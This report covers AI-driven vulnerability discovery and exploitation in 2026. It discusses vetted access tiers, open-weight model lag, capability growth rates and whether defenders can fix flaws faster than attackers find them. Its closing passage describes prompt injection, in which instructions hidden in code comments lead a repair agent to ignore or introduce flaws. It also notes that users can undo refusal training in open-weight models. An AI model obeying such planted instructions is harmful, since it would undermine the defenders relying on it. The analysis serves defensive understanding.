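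OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals of defensive work on several models, but not on the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red also reduces them on the newest models, permits authorised exploit writing, and adds models specialised in cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a physical security key to log in. OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to either tier.

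### What the public versions refuse, and how access ends

Anthropic's public models block two kinds of request by default, according to Cycode, a security company in the verification programme. The first kind, such as writing ransomware, has almost no defensive use, and Anthropic blocks it for everyone. The second kind, such as exploiting a flaw, is also part of legitimate security work, and Anthropic unblocks many of these requests for approved users. OpenAI's standard safeguards still allow anyone to review code for security and write patches.

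Anthropic also lets customers receive a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user who can write to a model can try to steer it towards an attack. A customer whose security product runs the model in the background receives only a patch or an alert, and cannot ask for an exploit. But someone could still submit stolen or open-source code for scanning and get a list of its flaws, so companies need to check who owns the code.

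Developers can withdraw restricted access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access if it sees activity that breaks its rules, and it usually requires users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI told individual users that they would lose access unless they secured their accounts by 1 October. Governments can also cut off access. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government used export controls to order that all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stop, although Anthropic's later models are still available.

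The developer of an open-weight model can't see who runs it or recall the copies, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Restricted access can therefore delay attackers only until someone releases an open-weight model that is good enough for their attacks.

### How far open-weight models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this delay by checking which older closed model each new open-weight model matches. In July 2026 it estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test used for the July estimate.

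The first was a set of 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or exploiting a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

In the second test, models attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

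A long attack can reveal differences between models that are hard to see on short tasks. In a hypothetical case where one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 97%, the two would look almost equal on single tasks, but the first would finish a 32-step attack 72% of the time and the second only 38%. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also had only a few simulated networks, so it considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one.

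Exploit writing may have a longer lag than either. In July AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 couldn't run its own code with any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so with 20 on average. Mythos Preview had exploited 18 of them by May, so on this measure Kimi K3 was well behind a model announced more than three months earlier. Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

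The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the result. If so, filters that stop public models from writing exploits could also keep models trained on their answers from learning to write them, because those answers would contain no examples.

#### The December result

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

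| Simulated network | Full attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Full attacks by Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus software, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Patched machines and one vulnerable website, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no planted weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the small differences between the models mean little. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good as Mythos 5 at this work and refused none of it, and each successful attack cost about $42. It was released about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after, so the lag was still within the July range.

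AISI's tests had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and they didn't cover exploit writing. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights, as Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A model with this weakness could still break into a company through stolen passwords and known flaws, but it might be much less useful against a well-protected browser. It is unclear whether someone could restore the skill by training the model further.

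Closed models had meanwhile improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027.

### How fast cyber ability doubles

Attackers must wait for the length of the lag, and the faster models improve, the more attackers gain when it ends. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

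In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, which used ten security professionals for comparison, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months from data on general software tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit.

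If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can, and a seven-month lag means about 2.8 times as long. Defenders with access to closed models therefore have a moderate lead over anyone using open-weight ones. If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, this lead would grow, but each improvement attackers received would also be larger.

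These rates are rough. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test couldn't measure the model's upper limit. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task to keep the results comparable with older ones. Without that cap, models succeeded so often that their upper limits were impossible to calculate.

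### Whether small models could already do it

Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that defenders needed a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had used to take over a server. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the short pieces of text that developers charge by.

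A subtler flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole flaw, though another came close. Fort concludes that expertise in building the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system and had been using it since mid-2025 to find flaws in important open-source software. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Bruce Schneier and other well-known commentators cited the test.

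The usual reply is that AISLE had already done the hard part by narrowing the search. A participant in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the small models' task to finding a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Mythos Preview had to search a whole project without knowing where the flaw was, or whether there was one.

AISLE's own follow-up supports the objection. Fort ran six of the models on both the flawed and the corrected FreeBSD code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. At those rates, a model that checked 1,000 functions, ten of them flawed, would report all ten flaws along with 660 false alarms, so only about one report in 67 would be real. Ordinary code might cause fewer false alarms than code that so closely resembles a flawed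 version, but a model could still pass AISLE's test and be a poor tool for searching a project.

The security company Semgrep tried something in between by giving models the whole OpenBSD file and telling them to find the flaw in it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that none of the five models, which included Opus 4.6 as well as open-weight models, gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep included as an open-source contender, came closest. It mentioned the right function every time but named it as the main problem only once.

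AISLE later built a simple system that found one of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, without being told where to look. This suggests that a skilled team could partly make up for a cheap model's weakness by dividing the search, running many attempts and checking the results. Attackers can do the same, and a government or an experienced criminal group could have started searching for flaws with AI before Mythos Preview existed.

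Writing exploits is different from finding flaws. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack was too long to send in one request, so the model split it across 15. None of the small models proposed this. Some suggested plausible alternatives, but AISLE didn't test them, and Fort is careful not to claim that these models could carry out the attack. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore probably delayed exploit writing more than it delayed the discovery of flaws.

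### Whether the lead is long enough to make repairs

A head start is useful only if defenders can install fixes before it ends. Anthropic's disclosure policy for 2026 gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 45 to install the patch. If both groups use all their time, the repair takes 135 days, or about 4.4 months. Attackers who are four months behind would catch up about two weeks before the repair is finished, while a seven-month lead would leave defenders 11 weeks to spare.

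But actual times can differ from the policy's limits. The calculation leaves out the time needed to find the flaw and check the report, and many users take much longer than 45 days to install a patch. The table adds two more realistic cases.

| Step | Browser maker, days | Policy limits only, days | Ordinary company using others' software, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 14 | 0 | 30 |
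| Checking it before the report | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Report to patch | 14 | 90 | 90 |
| Patch to installation | 7 | 45 | 107 |
| Total | 38 | 135 | 257 |

The browser's search time is the length of Anthropic's first search of Firefox. Its patch time is two weeks, the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws. The ordinary company's 107 days is the median from the Moody's study for flaws that attackers aren't known to use. The other figures in those two columns are invented, except the 90-day limit.

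The lag is between 122 and 213 days. The browser maker finishes well within 122 days, but the ordinary company takes more than 213. A hospital that takes 471 days to install a fix would need a head start more than twice as long as AISI's highest estimate for July.

Attackers may not need to catch up completely, because a weaker model may be able to work out a flaw from its patch. For ordinary companies, the dangerous period could begin when the patch appears on day 150, regardless of what open-weight models can do by then.

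The table also omits factors that give defenders more time. Criminals don't all adopt a new model on the day it comes out, and running a very large one takes expensive computers or a company willing to host it. If open models lag further behind closed ones in writing exploits than in other skills, defenders of software that is hard to exploit have longer than the table suggests. Defenders also gain a new lead whenever a better closed model comes out, though mainly on flaws that the previous model missed.

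### What had spread by December

In April, Anthropic did not say when similar capabilities would spread. On 2 June, it said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI had arguably already released a comparable model to the public. GPT-5.5 came out, with safeguards, about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. It completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for a later version of Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models was much wider on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. The partners' exclusive advantage was therefore brief in attacking networks but lasted longer in writing exploits.

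Anthropic itself soon made its more capable models public. On 2 June it wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that no other developer had them either, as far as it knew. A week later it announced Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model with filters that blocked cybersecurity work useful to both attackers and defenders. From then on, defenders' head start depended partly on how well those filters worked, because anyone with an account could use a model that attackers would want.

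Kimi K3.1 Pro met the second part of the forecast sooner than Anthropic expected, at least for attacks on networks. Its weights came out about five months after the forecast and seven months after the launch of Glasswing, and it refused nothing in AISI's tests. The forecast's reference to "many" companies is harder to support, since AISI called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model at this level. The forecast is unresolved for exploit writing, because Kimi K3 failed in July on ExploitBench, and no open-weight result has followed.

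Defenders who joined Glasswing in April had at least seven months before a comparable tool for attacking networks became available to everyone. Those who joined in June had about five months, and those who first got access through the October programme had about one month. The early partners, most of them large companies, had the most time to make repairs.

### The case against restriction

Critics of vetted access object to who gets left out. In June, when Anthropic had approved about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Small companies and volunteers had to wait for weaker public models or for the October programme. Even now, a small security-testing firm can get Red Team Access only if it has at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, or stronger proof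 such as an industry accreditation. A skilled newcomer may not meet either requirement.

Private companies with products to sell choose who gets access. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes their programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where competitive advantage depends partly on access to a model. A company that Anthropic rejects may have to compete with one it approved. Fort adds that restriction puts an essential defensive tool under one supplier's control and could discourage organisations from using the capable models they can already get.

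Defenders outside the United States have less certain access. Glasswing included organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. Anthropic bars Chinese firms completely. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier, and its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that defenders can lose a model for reasons unrelated to how they used it. A hospital abroad that built its security around one of these models would need a replacement ready.

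Restriction may do little to hold back the strongest attackers. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen urges the United States to speed up its own work on AI attacks as well as defence, and the reports don't establish that the hackers had anything as good as Mythos Preview. But within months a Chinese company had built Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is comparable to Mythos Preview for some tasks, and a government could obtain such a model before the public did.

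OpenAI has used some of these arguments to support wider but still restricted access. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for "democratizing cyber defense" by giving defensive tools to trusted users throughout society, and for stronger security around the most capable models. Anthropic has also widened access by opening Defense Access to individuals and offering $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source projects.

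Excluding small defenders does less harm when someone else can fix their software for them. People who had never heard of Glasswing received the Firefox fixes in an ordinary update, and an unrestricted release in April would have given attackers the same model before those fixes existed. A firm that writes its own software or has misconfigured its own network didn't benefit in this way, because no Glasswing partner was going to search its code or network for flaws. It needed its own access to a capable model, and the months of restriction helped it only if they also delayed less skilled attackers.

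## Whether finding and fixing flaws can give a lasting advantage

Restricted access stopped protecting defenders from AI-run network attacks when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, but the fixes defenders installed before then still work. The value of those fixes depends on how many other flaws attackers can find. If a program has few flaws, its maintainers could remove most of them during the defender's window and stay safer after it closes. If it has an almost endless number, attackers will find others and the advantage will be temporary.

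### Whether flaws can run out

Dan Geer, a security specialist, has framed this as the question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) summarises a pessimistic answer that Eric Rescorla gave in 2005. He argued that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one, so fixing it takes almost nothing away from attackers. He also argued that if both sides search harder, attackers gain more.

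Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in its original code less and less often. The decline was slow, and it didn't show that few flaws remained. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 dated from 1998.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different searchers find the same flaw. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, examined a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws those exploits used in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used bug reports for browsers and other software, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. If these rates stayed constant, a flaw would have a 75% chance of staying secret for five years at RAND's rate and a 33% chance at a rate of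 20%. RAND's collection probably contained flaws that were harder to find, since skilled people had chosen to keep them.

Both rates are low enough to support Rescorla's point about people who search with different tools and habits, but they may be a poor guide to searches by similar AI models.

### When both sides use similar models

Suppose an attacker's model finds five flaws in a program, and the defender has a 90% chance of having already fixed each one, independently of the others. The same calculation as in Lohn's thought experiment gives the attacker a 41% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. But if the attacker's model finds only flaws that the defender's model also found and the defender fixed, the chance is zero. The program may contain just as many undiscovered flaws in both cases.

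The table extends the independent case to more thorough defenders and to an attacker who finds more flaws.

| Chance that each flaw is already fixed | At least one open out of 5 | At least one open out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% |

If attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, a defender who misses a tenth as many flaws as before faces the same risk if the attacker finds ten times as many. The defender therefore has to keep improving as attackers improve to keep the risk from rising.

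A defender and an attacker using the same model may find different flaws, because its runs vary. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for a total of nearly $20,000, and the run that found the 1998 flaw cost under $50. If each run had a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 200 runs would have a 63% chance of finding it, and 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance. A defender who stopped after 200 runs could easily miss a flaw that an attacker with more money would find.

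The overlap between two searches can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another, working independently, finds 50, of which 25 are among the first team's 100. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 200. If 45 of the 50 had matched, the estimate would be only 111. But teams with similar models aren't independent. They tend to notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so this method would underestimate the total. Anthropic's report that rediscovery is rising is encouraging for defenders whose attackers use similar models, but even an exact figure would be weak evidence that a better model would find few new flaws.

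Defenders have a further advantage when an attack needs several flaws, because fixing one of them is enough to stop it, as the training company PentesterLab (2026) points out. Suppose an attacker needs three kinds of flaw and has found five of each, again with a 90% chance that the defender has fixed each one. The chance that at least one of every kind is still open is 0.41³, or about 7%. Repair therefore helps the maker of a well-protected browser much more than the owner of a website that a single login flaw would expose.

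PentesterLab also argues that teams who sell exploits have to use weaker open-weight models, because they work in secrecy and can't send their targets' code to a commercial AI service. This disadvantage shrinks whenever open-weight models catch up, whereas the benefit of a broken link lasts until the attacker finds a replacement.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled what happens when both sides put more effort into searching. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker finds an average of A × (N − D) / N flaws that the defender misses.

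The middle column below applies the formula to a system with ten flaws when both sides put in equal effort. The last column changes the model so that defenders fix only half of the flaws they find.

| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

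In the original model, the attacker's supply grows until both sides reach an effort of five, then shrinks to nothing at ten.

This result assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns to effort, keep the basic pattern. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. They thought highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, so they judged the short-term effect of automation to be ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to benefit decisively if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

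The model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In the last column, where defenders fix only half of what they find, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found everything, so the phase that favours defenders never comes. In November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. Where so few flaws are fixed, more searching could keep helping attackers unless repair becomes much faster.

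Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't directly represent a head start, because both sides apply all their effort at once in a single round, but its formula can illustrate one. When both sides have an effort of two, or both have an effort of eight, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If the defender reaches eight while the attacker is still at two, the average falls to 0.4. It returns to 1.6 when the attacker also reaches eight. The head start spares the defender the worst period, in the middle of the table, but the defender has to keep searching until few flaws remain to gain a more lasting advantage.

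### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

Firefox gives some idea of how close a well-staffed defender can get to that point. Anthropic's first search, with Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Two months later, Firefox 150 included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some of the bugs Mozilla fixed around that time were 15 or 20 years old, so Opus 4.6 had left many old flaws for a better model to find.

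Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that the result persuaded Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they were pleased with their progress but had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

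If Firefox were running out of flaws, the number of fixes should eventually fall.

| Period or release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026, each month | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 158, 13 October 2026 | 77 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October 2026 | 167 |

Firefox 158 and 159, both released in October, contained 244 fixes in total (窓の杜, *「Firefox 158」が正式公開*, 2026; Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). That is 42% fewer than in all of April's releases but about ten times as many as in a typical month in 2025. Two releases are too few to establish whether the drop since April is the start of a decline, and the second had more than twice as many fixes as the first.

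Changes in how Mozilla counts also make the months between hard to compare. Mozilla's (2026) notice for Firefox 155, published on 1 September, has 29 entries, but four of them each cover an unstated number of bugs. By October, every such bug had its own entry, according to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that these public records are an unreliable measure of security anyway, because companies don't have to publish entries for flaws they find themselves. The April total is less affected because Mozilla counted individual bugs for it.

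The severity ratings show no sign that serious flaws are running out first. Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 as high severity, and 65% of those in Firefox 159. The ratings mostly reflect the kind of crash, so the flaws could be getting harder to exploit without the ratings changing.

Newer models also keep finding more flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The October notice credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding at least five high-severity flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and WebAssembly code. Claude had started its own search in the JavaScript engine eight months earlier. Some of these flaws may be in new code, but it would be surprising if all were. Defenders can find most of the flaws that one model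 can detect, and a better model then finds more. Grinstead's comment that each round of work left fewer and subtler bugs is therefore compatible with Mythos 5.2 finding twice as many as its predecessor.

Results from the Linux kernel follow the same pattern. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws with older GPT models. They found about 600 after organising the models' work more like Anthropic's searches with Mythos, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. That was more than they could properly research and report with proposed fixes. The count more than tripled because the method improved, so it can't show how many flaws the kernel has left.

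WeLiveSecurity's Tony Anscombe still thinks discovery could be approaching a peak, because the software written over the past 30 years is finite and AI might eventually finish searching it. After that, only better models would find more old flaws. He admits this may be misplaced optimism. Microsoft's monthly totals had not peaked by the summer. They rose from 118 in May to 622 in July, and October's total was more than twice July's.

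*AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Mozilla's Firefox team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, believes AI is advancing fast enough for the team to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If he is right, Firefox's advantage could last as long as Mozilla sustains that effort, but many volunteer projects couldn't divert a quarter of their work to security.

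### The comparison with fuzzing

Anthropic bases part of its long-term optimism on the history of fuzzing. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, others worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues say attackers did, but fuzzers have since become an essential tool for defenders. They expect that language models will also eventually help defenders more than attackers, after a difficult transition. During that transition, attackers could gain more if AI companies release models carelessly.

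FFmpeg's history supports part of this comparison. Google's long fuzzing campaign found fewer crashes in each round, so defenders did use up many of the flaws that fuzzing could find. But even when one method stops finding flaws in a program, another can still find many. Fuzzers missed the slice flaw, and for years they missed a similar mistake in Firefox's code for tables on web pages. Adding more than 65,535 rows to a table could overflow a 16-bit number, which can't hold anything larger.

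Fuzzing also improved more slowly than language models have. Defenders could use the same kind of fuzzer for years and gradually run out of new bugs to find with it. AI searches found 22 vulnerabilities for a Firefox release in February 2026 and, with a new model, 271 for a release in April. While models improve that fast, defenders have to search their old code again with each new model, and attackers may sometimes search it first.

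A fuzzer only finds inputs that crash a program, so an attacker still needs the skill to build an exploit. The best models can build exploits too. According to EconoTimes, GPT-6 Cyber developed 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater privileges on Linux. The history of fuzzing is therefore a poor guide to how many more people will be able to attack with AI.

Carlini and colleagues describe the past 20 years as fairly stable, with attacks in 2026 taking much the same form as in 2006. On that account, fuzzing helped defenders keep pace with attackers but not win decisively. The history of fuzzing is good evidence that language models will become routine tools for defence, but much weaker evidence for Holley's hope.

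### Keeping new flaws out

Defenders can't eliminate flaws by removing old ones if programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Each month, its maintainers remove 20% of the remaining flaws, and new code adds 20. After a year the program has about 160 flaws, and the number eventually settles at 100, because maintainers then remove 20 a month, as many as programmers add. If checks before release stopped 90% of the new flaws, the number would settle at 10. If AI instead doubled the amount of new code without making it safer, the number would settle at 200.

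Anthropic expects the long-term advantage to come from models fixing bugs before new code ships. Mozilla said in May that it planned to have models scan each change to Firefox as programmers add it. In an earlier example from Murphy and Stone, Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release. A flaw that never reaches users needs no update on their machines and gives attackers no patch to study. The developer can also search every new version before attackers can, even when they have the same model.

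A better model may later find flaws that the pre-release check missed, and a fix can introduce a new flaw. Developers would therefore have to search released code again whenever a better model appeared. They would still have much less to repair than if they had never checked the code before release.

Safer programming languages can prevent some mistakes. A memory-safe language such as Rust normally stops a program from writing outside its reserved space or using memory it has already released (a use-after-free error). Memory errors like these made up most of Claude's first finds in Firefox, and use-after-free errors still appear throughout the October notice. But the flaw that Mythos Preview found in a program for running virtual machines was a memory error, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. Such programs have to handle raw memory addresses to communicate with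 hardware, and memory-safe languages let programmers turn off the usual checks to do so. Safer languages also don't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting to require a password.

Changing a program's design can have a similar effect. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each escape separately, Mozilla made the prototypes in the browser's privileged process unchangeable by default. When Mozilla later used AI to search Firefox for flaws, it saw in its logs that the models had tried the same kind of escape many times and that the new design had blocked them. This is better evidence of a lasting advantage than individual fixes are, because the protection held against models that didn't exist when Mozilla built it. However, the models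 did find a gap in another protection, the barrier that Firefox puts around code from outside libraries.

The strongest guarantee would come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets an exact description of what it should do. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still write particular programs in a way that allows a proof. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, and Murphy and Stone think AI may make them practical for some well-equipped companies. But a proof covers only what people thought to specify. If the description of a payroll system lets every employee see everyone's salary, a program with that flaw can still be proved correct.

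All these methods are easiest to apply to new software. A company that still depends on a 20-year-old program has to translate, rebuild or replace it first. Carlini and colleagues suggest that models can speed this up, but someone still has to find out which other systems rely on the old program and test the new one with them. Murphy and Stone's "trailing-edge organizations" are the least likely to do this work, although they have the most to gain from it.

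### Schneier's unknowns and the attacks that remain

In an optimistic essay from April, Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines networks in which AI agents continually find flaws and repair them. Schneier lists five unknowns that could decide whether anything like this happens:

1. How well AI can find flaws in commercial software without its source code. Mythos Preview has since done this for some browsers and operating systems.
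2. How much better AI will become at writing secure code.
3. How quickly AI can produce reliable updates, and how quickly customers can install them. Models have made more progress with the updates than customers have with installing them.
4. How many flaws there are, how easy they are to find, whether AI will find the subtle ones, and how closely attackers work together. The searches of Firefox and Linux show that AI can find subtle flaws, but not how many remain.
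5. Whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on.

The second unknown matters more as AI writes more of the world's software. In April, Schneier described AI-written programs as generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because models learn from insecure code and partly because many people who ask for programs don't understand security. Models that search for flaws could help by flagging faulty programs to the models that wrote them. Mozilla has also warned that AI may make programs too complex for people to understand, and that their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. A reader quotes this warning below Schneier's post on the 271 flaws.

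Schneier expects people to use AI to write more programs for a single person or organisation, sometimes deleting them after use. Outsiders usually couldn't download such a program to study it, and a flaw in it wouldn't expose millions of users. But many of these programs will stay on networks for years, and their owners may have nobody to maintain them.

Abandoned devices are harder to protect. Many internet-connected cameras and appliances have no security team behind them, and some can't accept updates. Their makers won't repair them, however good the tools become. Schneier suggests that an AI system in front of such a device could recognise and block attacks, which would protect it for as long as somebody kept the system running.

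If flaws became scarce, the remaining ones would be harder to find and more valuable, so attackers might save them for important targets or use them against many victims at once before anyone could respond. Attackers can spread the cost of finding a flaw over many victims. Schneier thinks defenders would need to share discoveries widely to spread their costs similarly, perhaps through a market that pays whoever finds a flaw and writes the patch.

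About two-thirds of the break-ins in Mandiant's survey began without an exploit, so even perfect software would not have stopped them. AI already helps attackers deceive people, for example by imitating a colleague's voice or face. Defenders could use AI to watch for unusual behaviour, such as someone suddenly using an accountant's login to copy thousands of files, but Schneier is unsure whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in this contest.

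Defensive AI would become a target. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a comment in a program it is checking. A repair agent that followed those instructions could ignore a flaw or add a new one, and an agent with permission to change every server could spread the mistake throughout a company. Schneier doesn't know whether anyone will ever fully solve this problem.
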